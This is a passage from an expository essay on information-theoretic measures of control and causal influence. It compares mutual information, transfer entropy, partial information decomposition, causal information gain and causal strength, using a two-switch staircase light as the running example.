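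But this explanation depends on the type of controller. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, objects that typical feedback mechanisms don't hold the controlled variable constant. The simplest kind, a proportional controller, sets its output in proportion to the current error, O = k(R − P). If R is fixed, the output is an exact function of P, so their correlation is −1 and only the precision of the measurements limits their mutual information. Kennaway reports a correlation of −0.041 between O and P for a proportional controller and describes the reference as constant. But the same table lists a correlation of 0.997 between the reference and P, which is impossible for a constant, so the reference must have varied in that run.

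Good regulation therefore doesn't always destroy the information. Mutual information doesn't depend on scale, so a tiny error can carry as many bits as a large one if the instruments can detect it. But if a thermometer rounds to the nearest degree and the thermostat keeps the room within a tenth of a degree of 20 °C, the readings never change and the information is zero again.

When Kennaway varied the reference R independently of the disturbance in another run, the correlation between output and controlled variable rose to 0.718, or 0.52 bits by the same conversion. The reference and the controlled variable had a correlation of 0.998, or 4.0 bits. This is information between a goal and an outcome, which Wentworth used to measure optimisation. Yet the output had a correlation of −0.002 with the error R − P, which was the output's only direct cause.

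Kennaway found that delays within the loop made little difference as long as they were short enough for the controller to remain stable, which here means below about 0.01 seconds. But comparing the output with the controlled variable P a fraction of a second later can also restore the link between them. If the disturbance's correlation with its own later values falls off like a bell curve, the output and the later value of P can have a correlation of up to 0.61, or 0.33 bits of mutual information. A high output means that the disturbance is low and will probably rise, and a rising disturbance pushes P up slightly. The correlation therefore comes from the disturbance, which affects both, and not from a delay in the output's effect.

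Faster disturbances don't necessarily make the output correlate with P either. Kennaway reduced the gain to 1, so that the controller took about a second to respond, and made the disturbance vary within a tenth of a second. The controller could no longer keep up, but its output remained uncorrelated with P because it was still the running total of past errors.

Noise can raise or lower mutual information. In Kennaway's main example, measuring both O and D is enough to predict P perfectly, because P is their sum. But when Kennaway hid a tenth of the disturbance's variance, the sum of the output and the measured disturbance had a correlation of only 0.132 with P, which corresponds to 0.013 bits of mutual information. The hidden part had a standard deviation of 0.32, compared with 0.05 for P. A better controller makes P vary less, so such noise hides P's variations more easily.

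Random errors in an action can make it share information with its effect. If the world's switch is up one time in ten and the agent miscopies it one time in ten, the agent's switch and the light share 0.21 bits. But if the world's switch is equally likely to be up or down, they share no information despite the errors, because the relationship between them reverses with the position of the world's switch and the two cases cancel out.

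An experimenter can instead disturb the system deliberately. Kennaway describes a method from William Powers called the Test for the Controlled Variable. The experimenter does something that should change the variable, such as holding a candle near a thermostat. If the variable barely moves and something else changes in the opposite direction, a control system is probably at work. In this example, the temperature at the thermostat stays the same, the furnace runs less and the rest of the room gets colder. The disturbance must be small enough for the controller to counteract. A stronger one would move the variable, but only by taking the system out of its normal operation.

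*Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) proves that experiments can identify causal structure by setting variables from outside, under a weaker assumption that allows effects to cancel. It recommends prioritizing these experiments over tests of independence.

### Synergy between the switches

The coin-tossing agent doesn't regulate the light, so regulation can't be what hides its effect. The light is on half the time, which gives it a full bit of entropy, but knowing the position of the agent's switch doesn't help us predict whether it is on. If we also know the position of the world's switch, we can predict the light exactly. The table compares I(A;Y) with the outward flow, I(A;Y|D), when D is equally likely to be up or down.

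| Policy | I(A;Y) | I(A;Y\|D) |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Copy D, with one error in ten | 0 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Copy D exactly | 0 bits | 0 bits |

For someone who doesn't know D, the agent's switch gives no information about the light, because the cases where the two match and those where they are opposite cancel out. Information that two variables provide only in combination is called synergy. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) compares it to receiving an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it, since you need both to read the message.

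Conditioning on D reveals the coin-tossing agent's effect but not the perfectly copying agent's, because D already determines the copying agent's switch position. To find the copying agent's influence, we have to consider switch positions that never occur under its policy.

Both zeros violate Faithfulness. *TCD-Arena* (2026), a set of tests for methods that infer causal links from time series, mentions xor and deterministic relationships as sources of violations other than cancelling paths. The coin-tossing agent is an example of an xor relationship, and under the copying policy there is also a deterministic one.

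The zero for the coin-tossing agent depends on D being up with probability 0.5. If the probability is 0.4 instead, the agent's switch and the light share 0.03 bits. The argument that exact coincidences are improbable therefore applies to this agent, but not to the perfect copier, whose switch shares no information with the light whatever the probability that D is up.

### Transfer entropy and what it adds

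Transfer entropy is a popular way to measure the influence of one time series on another. The transfer entropy from X to Y is

T(X → Y) = I(Yₜ; past of X | past of Y)

Transfer entropy from X to Y measures how much X's past improves a prediction of Y that already uses Y's own past. Schreiber introduced it in *Measuring Information Transfer* because mutual information, even with a time lag, does not distinguish information that passes between two systems from information they share through a common history. For instance, two lamps that blink in time with each other share 1 bit of mutual information, but the transfer entropy between them is zero because each lamp's past already predicts its next state. Schreiber found the same values in a chain of chaotic systems whose elements had settled into a cycle of two states.

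James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, argue that transfer entropy nevertheless doesn't measure a flow of information. By a flow from X to Y, they mean information in Y that comes from X's past alone. Their first example works like a lamp with a push-button that reverses its state. Each second, someone tosses a coin to decide whether to press the button, so

Yₜ = Xₜ₋₁ xor Yₜ₋₁

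The transfer entropy from the button to the lamp is 1 bit per second, but the record of presses doesn't predict the lamp's state unless we know its initial state. We could equally start with the presses and find that the lamp's past adds 1 bit. The lamp's state has only 1 bit of entropy, so both calculations measure the same bit, which comes from the button and the lamp's past together. James and colleagues conclude that transfer entropy overestimates the flow.

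In their other example, two independent coin tosses determine a third variable a moment later:

Zₜ = Xₜ₋₁ xor Yₜ₋₁

If both staircase switches are set by new coin tosses every second, the transfer entropy from either switch to the light is zero. Transfer entropy therefore underestimates the switches' influence, since together they completely determine the light. Conditioning on the other switch as well gives 1 bit for each, which would imply that 2 bits flow into a light that has only 1 bit of entropy.

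The error comes from treating conditioning as subtraction. Conditioning on Y's past removes information that X's past duplicates, but adds information that the two pasts provide only together. James and colleagues extend the criticism to directed information, which they describe as essentially a sum of transfer entropies. The criticism therefore also applies to Abel and colleagues' measures of plasticity and outward flow. When the coin-tossing agent sees D before it acts, its outward flow is 1 bit, all of which is synergy with D.

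Whether this is a fault depends on what the measure is for. Someone who can see the lamp can always make sure it is on, by pressing the button or leaving it alone, so 1 bit is the right value for the push-button when measuring control by an informed agent, even though the bit doesn't come from the button alone. James and colleagues accept transfer entropy as a measure of improved prediction and object only to interpreting it as a flow of information.

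One of Schreiber's successful tests also depends on synergy. In a chain of simple chaotic systems, each weakly driven by its neighbour, the mutual information between neighbours was exactly zero while the transfer entropy was positive. According to the probabilities Schreiber derives, the coupling makes each element slightly more likely to become the xor of its own state and its neighbour's. A measure that excludes synergy, such as intrinsic transfer entropy, would miss this coupling. *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017) compares intrinsic with ordinary transfer entropy to check whether synergy is present.

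### Dividing information into parts

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to separate synergy from other information. Their partial information decomposition divides what two sources tell us about a target into four parts. Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one of them (which gives two parts), and synergistic information only from both together. For the two switches and the light,

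I(A,D;Y) = redundant + unique to A + unique to D + synergistic
I(A;Y) = redundant + unique to A
I(D;Y) = redundant + unique to D

Subtracting the last equation from the first gives I(A;Y|D) = unique to A + synergistic, which is why conditioning can either raise or lower the information an action seems to carry.

Three equations can't determine four unknown parts, so we usually need a separate definition of one part, normally redundancy. We don't need one for the switches if we assume that no part can be negative. Redundancy then can't exceed the smaller of I(A;Y) and I(D;Y), which is zero in every row below, so redundancy is zero too.

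| World's switch | Agent's switch | Redundant | Unique to agent | Unique to world | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up half the time | Coin toss | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Up one time in ten | Coin toss | 0 bits | 0.53 bits | 0 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Up half the time | Copies the world's | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In the second row, we can learn 0.53 bits about the light from the agent's switch when we know only that D is usually down. Seeing D as well provides the other 0.47 bits. In the last row, the light has no entropy, so there is no information to divide, and a better definition of redundancy couldn't reveal the agent's control.

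Without a definition of redundancy, we can still calculate I(A;Y|D) − I(A;Y), which equals synergy minus redundancy. Researchers often use this difference, called interaction information, as a measure of synergy. But Williams and Beer describe a system that has, by their definition, half a bit of synergy and half a bit of redundancy, so its interaction information is zero.

### Why researchers disagree about redundancy

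Williams and Beer defined redundancy by taking the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources give about each possible outcome, then averaging over the outcomes. Critics soon found that this gives a strange result when both switches are set by fair coin tosses and the target is their joint position, which has four equally likely values. Whatever the position is, seeing either switch reduces four possibilities to two, which is 1 bit of information, so the redundancy is also 1 bit. The definition gives this result even though the switches are independent and each tells us only about itself, because it compares the amounts of information and not their content.

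One proposed remedy is the identity property, which requires the redundancy in such a case to equal the mutual information between the two sources, here zero. In *Reconsidering unique information* (2014), Rauh and colleagues proved that no measure can have this property, satisfy Williams and Beer's axioms and avoid negative parts. Their counterexample uses three sources, which in the staircase example can be the two coin-tossed switches and the light. The target is the state of all three, which has 2 bits of entropy because any two determine the third. Each source provides 1 bit, and the total of 3 bits exceeds the target's 2, so some of the information must overlap. Yet any two sources are independent and together specify the whole target, so by the identity property no pair has any redundancy.

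Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, found a conflict that doesn't involve the identity property. They consider three requirements that ordinary mutual information meets:

- No part is negative.
- Information about a pair of targets equals the information about one target plus the information about the other once the first is known. This is the chain rule.
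- Relabelling the values of a variable changes nothing.

Their proof also uses the two switches in effect. Take two independent fair bits, A and D, as the sources, and let the target be A together with the light Y. By the chain rule, we can calculate the redundancy in either order:

1. Start with A. D provides no information about A, so the two sources share none. Once A is known, the source A has nothing to add about Y, so again they share none. The total is 0 bits.
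2. Start with Y. Neither switch alone provides any information about the light. Once the light is known, however, each switch reveals A completely, so they share 1 bit. The total is 1 bit.

The targets in the two cases differ only in the order of their two components, and swapping the components is a kind of relabelling. Since the results differ, no definition can meet all three requirements, although Matthias and colleagues prove that any two are compatible.

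A cleverer formula can't settle the disagreement, because every definition has to give up something and researchers differ on what. Some accept negative parts and interpret them as misinformation, meaning that a source makes the true outcome seem less likely. Others accept a result that depends on how the target is labelled, because they want redundancy to reflect the mechanism behind the data. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches, with no consensus on which is best.

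The number of parts is also an obstacle in larger systems. Two sources and a target require four parts, but Williams and Beer note that a system of nine variables can have more than 5 × 10²².

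## Measuring control by intervening instead of observing

An agent's switch can determine whether a light is on even when the two share no information. Two variables can also share information when neither affects the other, usually because of confounding, where a third variable affects both.

*Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2023) gives the example of an ice-cream shop. Warm and cold days are equally common, and the shop advertises on a quarter of all days, whatever the weather. Sales can be low, medium or high, and warm weather and advertising each raise them by one level. The number of people wearing shorts also has three levels. It is low on cold days and medium on warm ones, except that on one day in 64 it is one level higher.

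In the owner's records, the number of people in shorts would share 0.56 bits with sales (0.55 without rounding the entropies), while advertising would share only 0.41 bits. An owner who chose the variable with the most mutual information would try to raise sales by handing out free shorts. Sales would stay the same, because shorts are a sign of warm weather and don't affect how much ice cream people buy.

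### Causal entropy and causal information gain

Simoes and colleagues replace observation with intervention in the definition of mutual information. An experimenter sets X to the value x with probability p′(x), independently of everything else. They call this distribution the intervention protocol. Causal entropy is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after the intervention:

H_c(Y|do(X)) = Σ p′(x) H(Y|do(X = x))

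Causal information gain is the difference between this and the entropy of Y before anyone intervened:

I_c(Y|do(X)) = H(Y) − H_c(Y|do(X))

Sales at the shop have an entropy of 1.41 bits. Making people wear shorts doesn't change this. Once the shop decides whether to advertise, only the weather is uncertain, and 1 bit of entropy remains.

| Variable | Mutual information with sales | Causal information gain |
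|---|---|---|
| People in shorts | 0.56 bits | 0 bits |
| Advertising | 0.41 bits | 0.41 bits |

The two figures for advertising agree because nothing affects both advertising and sales.

If the gain is nonzero, X must affect Y, because without an effect, intervening on X would leave the distribution of Y, and therefore its entropy, unchanged. Unlike mutual information, the gain also has a direction. Two variables in an acyclic diagram can't both affect each other, so the gain between them is zero in at least one direction.

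But a gain of zero doesn't prove there is no effect. Simoes and colleagues' counterexample is a version of the two-switch example with the light relabelled. The world's switch D is up with probability q, and the agent copies it with an error rate that is also q. For q = 0.1, the light is on 10% of the time, and its entropy is 0.47 bits. If an experimenter holds the agent's switch down, the light is still on 10% of the time. If she holds it up, the light is on 90% of the time, but its entropy is still 0.47 bits. Moving the switch from down to up makes the light nine times as likely to be on, but the gain is zero because a light that is usually on is as predictable as one that is usually off.

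### When intervening adds uncertainty

A follow-up paper, *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024), proves that the gain can be negative, because setting a variable can raise the average uncertainty about another, which observing it never does.

The paper's example works like a machine with a lever. The machine always runs unless an operator pulls the lever, in which case it stops half the time. The operator pulls the lever one day in ten, so the machine stops on 5% of days, and its state has an entropy of 0.29 bits. (The paper gives 2.04 bits, which must be a mistake, because the entropy of a variable with two values can't exceed 1 bit.) Now an experimenter tosses a fair coin each day to decide whether to pull the lever. The machine is certain to run on half the days and has an even chance of stopping on the other half, so the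 causal entropy is 0.5 bits and the gain is 0.29 − 0.5 = −0.21 bits.

The gain doesn't obey the data-processing inequality either. Suppose a ball dropped into the left chute lands in one of two left bins at random, while a ball dropped into the right chute always lands in the only right bin. If people normally use both chutes equally often, the bin the ball lands in has an entropy of 1.5 bits, and the side it lands on has an entropy of 1 bit. An experimenter who always uses the left chute still has 1 bit of uncertainty about the bin but none about the side. The gain is therefore 0.5 bits for the bin and 1 bit for the side, although the chute affects the side only through the bin. The result makes sense here because the experimenter controls the side completely and the bin only partly.

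### Information flow

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, had already proposed a different measure based on interventions. Mutual information can also be written as

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x) p(y|x) log₂ [ p(y|x) / Σ p(x′) p(y|x′) ]

where the outer sum runs over x and y, and the inner one over x′. The fraction compares the probability of y for a particular x with its average over all values of X. Information flow replaces the observed probabilities of y with the probabilities after an intervention:

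I(X → Y) = Σ p(x) p(y|do(x)) log₂ [ p(y|do(x)) / Σ p(x′) p(y|do(x′)) ]

The weights p(x) are still the frequencies with which X takes its values without intervention. Information flow is therefore the mutual information between X and Y in an experiment that sets X at random with those frequencies. It is zero between the number of people in shorts and ice-cream sales.

Information flow is never negative, because it compares the outcomes of different interventions only with each other. Causal information gain also compares them with the situation before the experiment. For the same frequencies of X, the two are related by

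I_c(Y|do(X)) = I(X → Y) − [entropy of Y in the experiment − H(Y)]

The same relation holds for other frequencies if we replace the flow with the mutual information in the corresponding experiment. For example, if the ice-cream seller tossed a fair coin to decide whether to advertise, the entropy of sales would rise from 1.41 to 1.5 bits. The mutual information between advertising and sales would be 0.5 bits, and the gain would still be 0.41 bits.

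Ay and Polani also define the flow from X to Y when an experimenter holds other variables fixed. In one of their examples, restated here with the staircase switches, a coin toss sets both switches to the same position. The light is always off, so it shares no information with the coin, even given the position of one switch. But if an experimenter holds one switch in place, the coin still sets the other, and the flow from the coin to the light is 1 bit.

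### What happens when the agent copies

Now suppose that D is a fair coin toss and the agent copies it exactly. The information flow from the agent's switch A to the light Y is zero, because if an experimenter sets A and leaves D alone, the light is on half the time whichever position A is in.

The flow is still zero if the experimenter also holds D fixed, even though the light then depends only on A. Ay and Polani's formula weights each position of A by how often the agent would choose it after D is fixed, and an agent that copies D would always choose the same one. The flow is 1 bit only if the experimenter also sets A with a separate coin toss.

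The causal information gain from A to Y is 0 − 1 = −1 bit. The light is always off while the agent copies D, so its entropy is zero. When an experimenter takes over the agent's switch, the copying stops and the light's entropy rises to 1 bit, the same as that of the world's coin.

A negative value is hard to reconcile with the idea that the gain measures control. In their follow-up, Simoes and colleagues define the control X has over Y as the reduction in uncertainty about Y that results from intervening on X. By this definition, the agent's switch has negative control over the light, even though the agent always keeps the light off with it. The −1 bit describes how well an outsider who couldn't see D would do if they took over the switch, rather than how well the agent does.

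This problem affects every good regulator. The gain can't exceed H(Y), so the maximum gain falls as the agent makes Y more predictable. If the agent makes Y completely predictable, the gain can't be positive.

A negative gain can still help reveal regulation. In the two-switch example with D equally likely to be up or down, the size of the gain equals the entropy that the agent was removing. The lever example contains no regulation, but its gain is negative only because the experimenter pulls the lever more often than the operator did. If she had kept to the operator's frequencies, the gain would have equalled the mutual information between the lever and the machine, which is positive. A negative gain at the usual frequencies means that something affects both X and Y, as D does on the staircase, but it doesn't show that the arrangement has a purpose.

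### Postulates for causal strength

The flow from the coin-tossing agent's switch to the light is also zero when D is left alone. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, regard results like this as a defect. They wanted to measure the strength of an arrow in a causal diagram, and proposed five postulates for such a measure:

- If a set of arrows has zero strength, the diagram without them must still be consistent with the observed probabilities.
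- If the whole diagram is X → Y, the strength of the arrow is I(X;Y).
- The strength of X → Y depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on the joint distribution of those causes.
- The strength of X → Y is at least the mutual information between X and Y when Y's other direct causes are known.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every arrow in it.

Janzing and colleagues don't claim that every reasonable measure must satisfy all five, since the right measure may depend on its purpose.

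Information flow conflicts with the first postulate when the agent tosses a coin. The flow from the agent's switch to the light is zero, but if we deleted the arrow between them, we could no longer explain why the light depends on the agent's switch once D is known. Holding D fixed raises the flow to 1 bit but conflicts with the third postulate, as we can see by comparing two staircases. In one, the agent copies the world's switch, and the flow from the agent's switch is zero. In the other, the agent tosses a coin, the world's switch copies the agent's, and the flow is 1 bit. On both staircases, the switches always match and the light responds to them in the same way. The only difference is which switch moves first, and that should not affect how strongly the agent's switch acts on the light.

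Transfer entropy has a similar problem. Suppose two lamps each copy the other's last state with error rate ε. Since each lamp's state comes entirely from the other, the postulates imply that the strength of each connection is the mutual information between one lamp's state and the other's next state.

| Error rate | Transfer entropy | Strength implied by the postulates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.21 bits | 0.53 bits |
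| 1% | 0.06 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Close to 0 | Close to 0 bits | Close to 1 bit |

As the copying improves, a lamp's own state two steps earlier comes to predict its next state almost perfectly, so the other lamp's state adds little to the prediction. Janzing and colleagues point out that directed information has the same problem, because it also conditions on the past. The measures of plasticity and outward flow therefore have it too.

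### Cutting an arrow

The measure that Janzing and colleagues propose treats arrows as wires. To find the strength of the arrow from A to Y, imagine cutting the wire and feeding the loose end with random values. These values occur as often as those of A but are independent of everything else. The strength is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, between the original system and the one with the cut wire. For the two switches, it is

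C(A → Y) = Σ p(a,d,y) log₂ [ p(y|a,d) / Σ p(a′) p(y|a′,d) ]

Janzing and colleagues give vaccination as an example. Older people may be more likely to ask for a vaccine and less likely to benefit from it. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection corresponds to giving the same number of doses to people chosen at random, regardless of age or preference. The arrow's strength measures how much this changes the probabilities of infection.

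When the agent copies D, the light is certain to be off. If we cut the wire from the agent's switch and feed in coin tosses, the probability that the light is off falls to ½, so the strength is log₂ (1/½) = 1 bit. The measure detects the perfect copier's influence because cutting the wire disturbs the match between the two switches.

Janzing and colleagues prove that the strength is the sum of two terms. The first is I(A;Y|D), the information the agent's switch provides about the light when D is known. The second is the divergence between the light's distributions given D before and after the cut, and it accounts for all of the perfect copier's strength. This second term is zero if A and D are independent, so all of the coin-tossing agent's strength comes from the first.

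The table compares the measures when D is equally likely to be up or down.

| Policy | Flow, D left alone | Flow, D held fixed | Causal information gain | Strength of A → Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Copy D, with one error in ten | 0 bits | 0.47 bits | −0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| Copy D exactly | 0 bits | 0 bits | −1 bit | 1 bit |

The flow with D held fixed is the same as the outward flow in directed information. Since nothing in the diagram affects D, holding it in a position has the same consequences as seeing it there.

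The strengths of single arrows don't add up to their combined strength. When the agent copies D exactly, the arrow from the world's switch also has a strength of 1 bit, but the two arrows together still have only 1 bit. In backup systems, the combined strength can exceed the sum. If a heater follows the majority of three identical sensors, cutting any one wire has no effect, because the other two still form a majority. Each arrow has zero strength, while the three together have up to 1 bit, so testing the wires one at a time would wrongly suggest that none of the sensors matter.

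### Causal specificity in biology

Philosophers of biology developed a related measure to compare genes with other causes. A radio's power switch and its tuning dial both affect what we hear, but the dial is a more specific cause because its different positions select different stations. Simoes and colleagues describe a cause as maximally specific if each intervention on it makes the effect certain and no two interventions have the same effect.

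In *Measuring causal specificity*, Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues proposed an information-theoretic measure of this property and applied it to DNA and other factors in a simple model of how cells make messenger RNA. According to Simoes and colleagues, this measure is the causal information gain when every intervention is equally likely. The copying agent's gain is −1 bit for any weighting of the two switch positions, so weighting them equally doesn't raise it.

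A single number in bits can't fully describe specificity. A dial with one position for each of four stations provides 2 bits of information about the station, and so does a dial with two positions for each station, but only the first has a different effect for every setting. *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction* (2019) therefore adds a second measure of specificity, and uses both to separate causes that merely permit an effect from those that determine which effect occurs.

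Biologists and philosophers also disagree about what such measures imply about genes. Weber (2017), in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, notes that Griffiths and colleagues used their measure to assess the claim that genes are more specific causes than other mechanisms in the cell, such as alternative splicing, and found important difficulties with that claim. Weber argues that defenders of the claim can answer these difficulties.

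### Choosing the interventions

Griffiths and colleagues stress that specificity isn't well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause. The same is true of most measures based on interventions. Suppose D is up one time in ten and the experimenter can't see it. How much information her settings of the agent's switch share with the light depends on how often she chooses each position:

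| Agent's switch is up | Information between switch and light |
|---|---|
| Half the time | 0.53 bits |
| One time in ten | 0.21 bits |
| Never | 0 bits |

Each choice answers a different question. Ay and Polani use the frequencies that occur naturally, while equal frequencies give this channel's capacity.

Janzing and colleagues considered basing their measure on capacity, which they call potential influence, but preferred mutual information, which they call factual influence. One reason is that capacity can depend on the effects of settings that rarely occur, and those effects are hard to estimate from limited data.

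Empowerment is a measure based on interventions, even though its formula contains ordinary conditional probabilities, p(o|a). A lemma in Simoes and colleagues' follow-up explains why. If an experimenter sets X at random, independently of everything else, the cases where X = x have exactly the distribution that do(X = x) would produce. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's definition meets this condition by removing the arrows from the world to the actions. Empowerment is therefore the maximum mutual information between actions an experimenter sets at random and the agent's later observation.

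The lemma doesn't apply to records of an agent that responds to its surroundings. If the agent copies D, the light is always off under p(y|a) but on half the time under p(y|do(a)).

### What the records leave out

To calculate the strength of the copying agent's arrow, we need to know what the light does when the two switches differ, which never happens while the agent copies D exactly. A record of the staircase would look the same if the bulb had burnt out, and the strength would then be zero. Janzing and colleagues acknowledge that even someone who knows the causal diagram can't learn these probabilities from observation.

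Ay and Polani give a similar example. A coin toss sets two switches to the same position, and a light is on when both are up. In one version, the light always copies the left switch. In the other, it copies the left switch only if the switches match, and otherwise goes on or off at random. Both versions produce the same records and have the same possible causes for each variable. But if an experimenter holds the right switch fixed, the information flow from the left switch to the light is 1 bit in the first version and 0.31 bits in the second.

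If the agent made a few mistakes, all the switch positions would appear in the records, and researchers could then estimate the strength without intervening in the system. Janzing and colleagues describe a method that first learns how Y depends on its causes, then shuffles the recorded values of X among the observations to simulate the cut wire. In tests on simulated linear systems, the estimates were not noticeably worse with six variables than with three. The estimates were far off when the relationship between the variables was almost free of noise, which is also the condition in which a good regulator works.

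The alternative is to experiment by taking over the agent's switch, which suspends regulation for as long as the experiment lasts. This hardly matters for a staircase light, but it might for a pacemaker. The experiment also requires access to the action itself, whereas the Test for the Controlled Variable needs only a mild disturbance from outside.

### Potential influence and actual use

Even with all the probabilities known, the strength of the arrow is 1 bit whether the agent tosses a coin, makes mistakes or always keeps the light off. This value shows that cutting the wire would make a difference, but not what the agent does with the wire. Causal information gain does differ between the three policies, but it reflects how much worse an outsider would do than the agent, and it is lowest for the best regulator.

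The strength is also an average over everything that might happen. *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* (2018) objects that an average doesn't show how influence differs from one run to another. Suppose a robot tosses a coin to decide whether to push a box left or right, but can reach the box only one time in ten. The strength of the arrow from its action to the box's movement is 0.1 bits, although the robot has 1 bit of influence when the box is within reach and none when it isn't.

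*Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes these situations by using I(S′;A|S=s), the mutual information between the action and the next state when the current state is s. For a policy that ignores the state, this is the state's contribution to Janzing and colleagues' strength. The robot's value is then 1 bit near the box and zero elsewhere. But if the robot always pushes the box left when it can reach it, the value is zero there too, because its action no longer varies. To find out that the robot could have pushed the box the other way, we would again have to choose its action ourselves.

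## Information that matters to a goal or to survival

Suppose an agent sees ten fair coins land and then bets on the first one, winning 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Its observations give it 10 bits of information about the coins, but 9 of those bits make no difference to its winnings. The mutual information between the coins and the bet also fails to separate useful information from useless information. An agent that copies the first coin always wins, and an agent that copies the second wins half the time, yet both bets share exactly 1 bit with the coins.

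Shannon intended his measure to treat all bits alike. He wanted to transmit messages accurately and explicitly set aside what they meant, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) point out in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*. Later researchers have tried to single out the bits that matter. Some calculate how little information a task requires, and others calculate how much an observation adds to an agent's reward. Kolchinsky and Wolpert test which information a system needs to keep existing.

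### The least information a task needs

In 2006, Polani and other colleagues proposed a measure they called relevant information. It is the least information about the state S that an agent's action A must carry for the agent to earn a given expected reward r:

I_min(r) = min of I(S;A), over all policies with expected reward of at least r

Relevant information is 1 bit for an agent that always wins its bet on the first coin, however many other coins it sees. It is zero for the agent that copies the second coin, because an agent that guessed blindly would win just as often. It is also zero for the player who entered the opposite string in the five-bit game, because a player with no information could do at least as well.

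In the two-switch example, suppose that darkness pays 1 and light pays 0, so that r is the probability that the light is off. The world's switch D is up half the time. Since Y = D xor A, anyone who knows the position of the agent's switch is exactly as uncertain about D as about the light:

H(D|A) = H(Y|A) ≤ H(Y) = H(r)

Subtracting from the 1 bit of entropy in D gives

I(D;A) ≥ 1 − H(r)

An agent that copies D with an error rate of 1 − r reaches this limit, so the limit equals the relevant information for any r from 0.5 to 1.

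| Expected reward | Least information |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 0.6 | 0.03 bits |
| 0.7 | 0.12 bits |
| 0.8 | 0.28 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.53 bits |
| 1 | 1 bit |

Raising the reward from 0.5 to 0.6 takes 0.03 bits, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 takes 0.47 bits, about 16 times as much. If using information reduces the reward, copying D exactly may therefore not be the best policy. For example, if each bit subtracts 0.5 from the reward, an agent that copies D exactly gets a net reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as an agent that ignores D. The best policy matches D 80% of the time, for a net reward of 0.8 − 0.14 = 0.66.

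The curve depends on how often D is up as well as on the task. If D is up only one time in ten, an agent that never touches its switch gets a reward of 0.9 without any information, and a higher reward r requires H(0.1) − H(r) bits.

### Sequences of decisions

When an agent makes many decisions, a measure of its information needs to cover all of them. Tishby and Polani proposed such a measure, called information-to-go, in 2011. It covers all the information that the agent and its environment process over possible futures, and it splits into one part for the agent's decisions and another for the environment's responses (Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues, 2021, *A space of goals*).

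Related measures differ mainly in what they compare the agent's choices with. InfoRL, for example, compares them with a default plan in which all actions are equally likely. Suppose a walker can go in four directions, but her goal is always somewhere to the north-east, so she tosses a coin between north and east at every step. Her choices carry no information about where she is, but InfoRL still counts log₂ 4 − log₂ 2 = 1 bit per step because she never goes south or west. Archer and colleagues prefer to compare each choice with how often the agent takes that action overall, which gives zero bits. By this measure, a walker who follows a fixed compass bearing uses no information, so a long but simple route can require less information than a short one with many turns.

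The best policy is also harder to find than in the calculation of empowerment, where the search can't get stuck. In the doctoral thesis *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Fox (2016) explains that an agent's attention and actions can each be the best response to the other and still be a poor combination. For example, a driver who never looks at the fuel gauge can't make plans that depend on it, and if the driver's plans don't depend on the gauge, looking at it is wasted effort. An algorithm that alternates between improving attention and improving action would change neither.

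Marzen (2025), in *Resource-rational reinforcement learning and sensorimotor causal states, and resource-rational maximiners*, puts separate limits on processing from an agent's history to its sensory state and from that state to its action. The highest rewards possible under each pair of limits form a surface, which Marzen proposes as a benchmark for animals and machines. Marzen also warns against reading mutual information as the length of a message. The agent that matches D 80% of the time needs only 0.28 bits by the formula, but its switch is up half the time, so reporting a single action takes a full bit. Coding many actions together can bring the average per action closer to 0.28 bits, but an agent that has to act immediately can't wait for a batch.

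### Limits for controllers and robots

Engineers face this problem when they steer a drone or a vehicle over a slow radio link. Atay, Chandrasekaran and Kostina (2026), in *Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control*, ask how many bits per step the link must carry to keep the average cost of control below a target. Let F be the least directed information per step, from the states of the system to the controller's actions, that meets the target. This is the flow that Abel and colleagues call plasticity, with states in place of observations. Atay and colleagues prove that over n steps the necessary rate R satisfies

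F ≤ R ≤ F + log₂(F + 3.4) + 2 + 1/n

Researchers already knew the lower limit for linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. The new result extends it to nonlinear systems and adds the upper limit.

The gap is unimportant for large systems. If F is 1,000 bits per step, the upper limit is about 12 bits higher, or 1.2%. For the staircase, the gap is too wide to be useful. Suppose a new coin toss sets D at every step, and the agent should keep the light off 80% of the time. The theorem places the necessary rate between 0.28 and about 4.2 bits per step, although sending D's position every time takes only 1 bit per step. Sending it on three steps out of five and guessing on the others takes 0.6 bits per step and also achieves 80%.

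Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, start from the sensor and ask how well any policy could perform with it. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1. For a single decision, let R₀ be the best expected reward without the sensor and R the best with it. Then R can't exceed the largest p for which

p log₂(p/R₀) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − R₀)) ≤ I(O;S)

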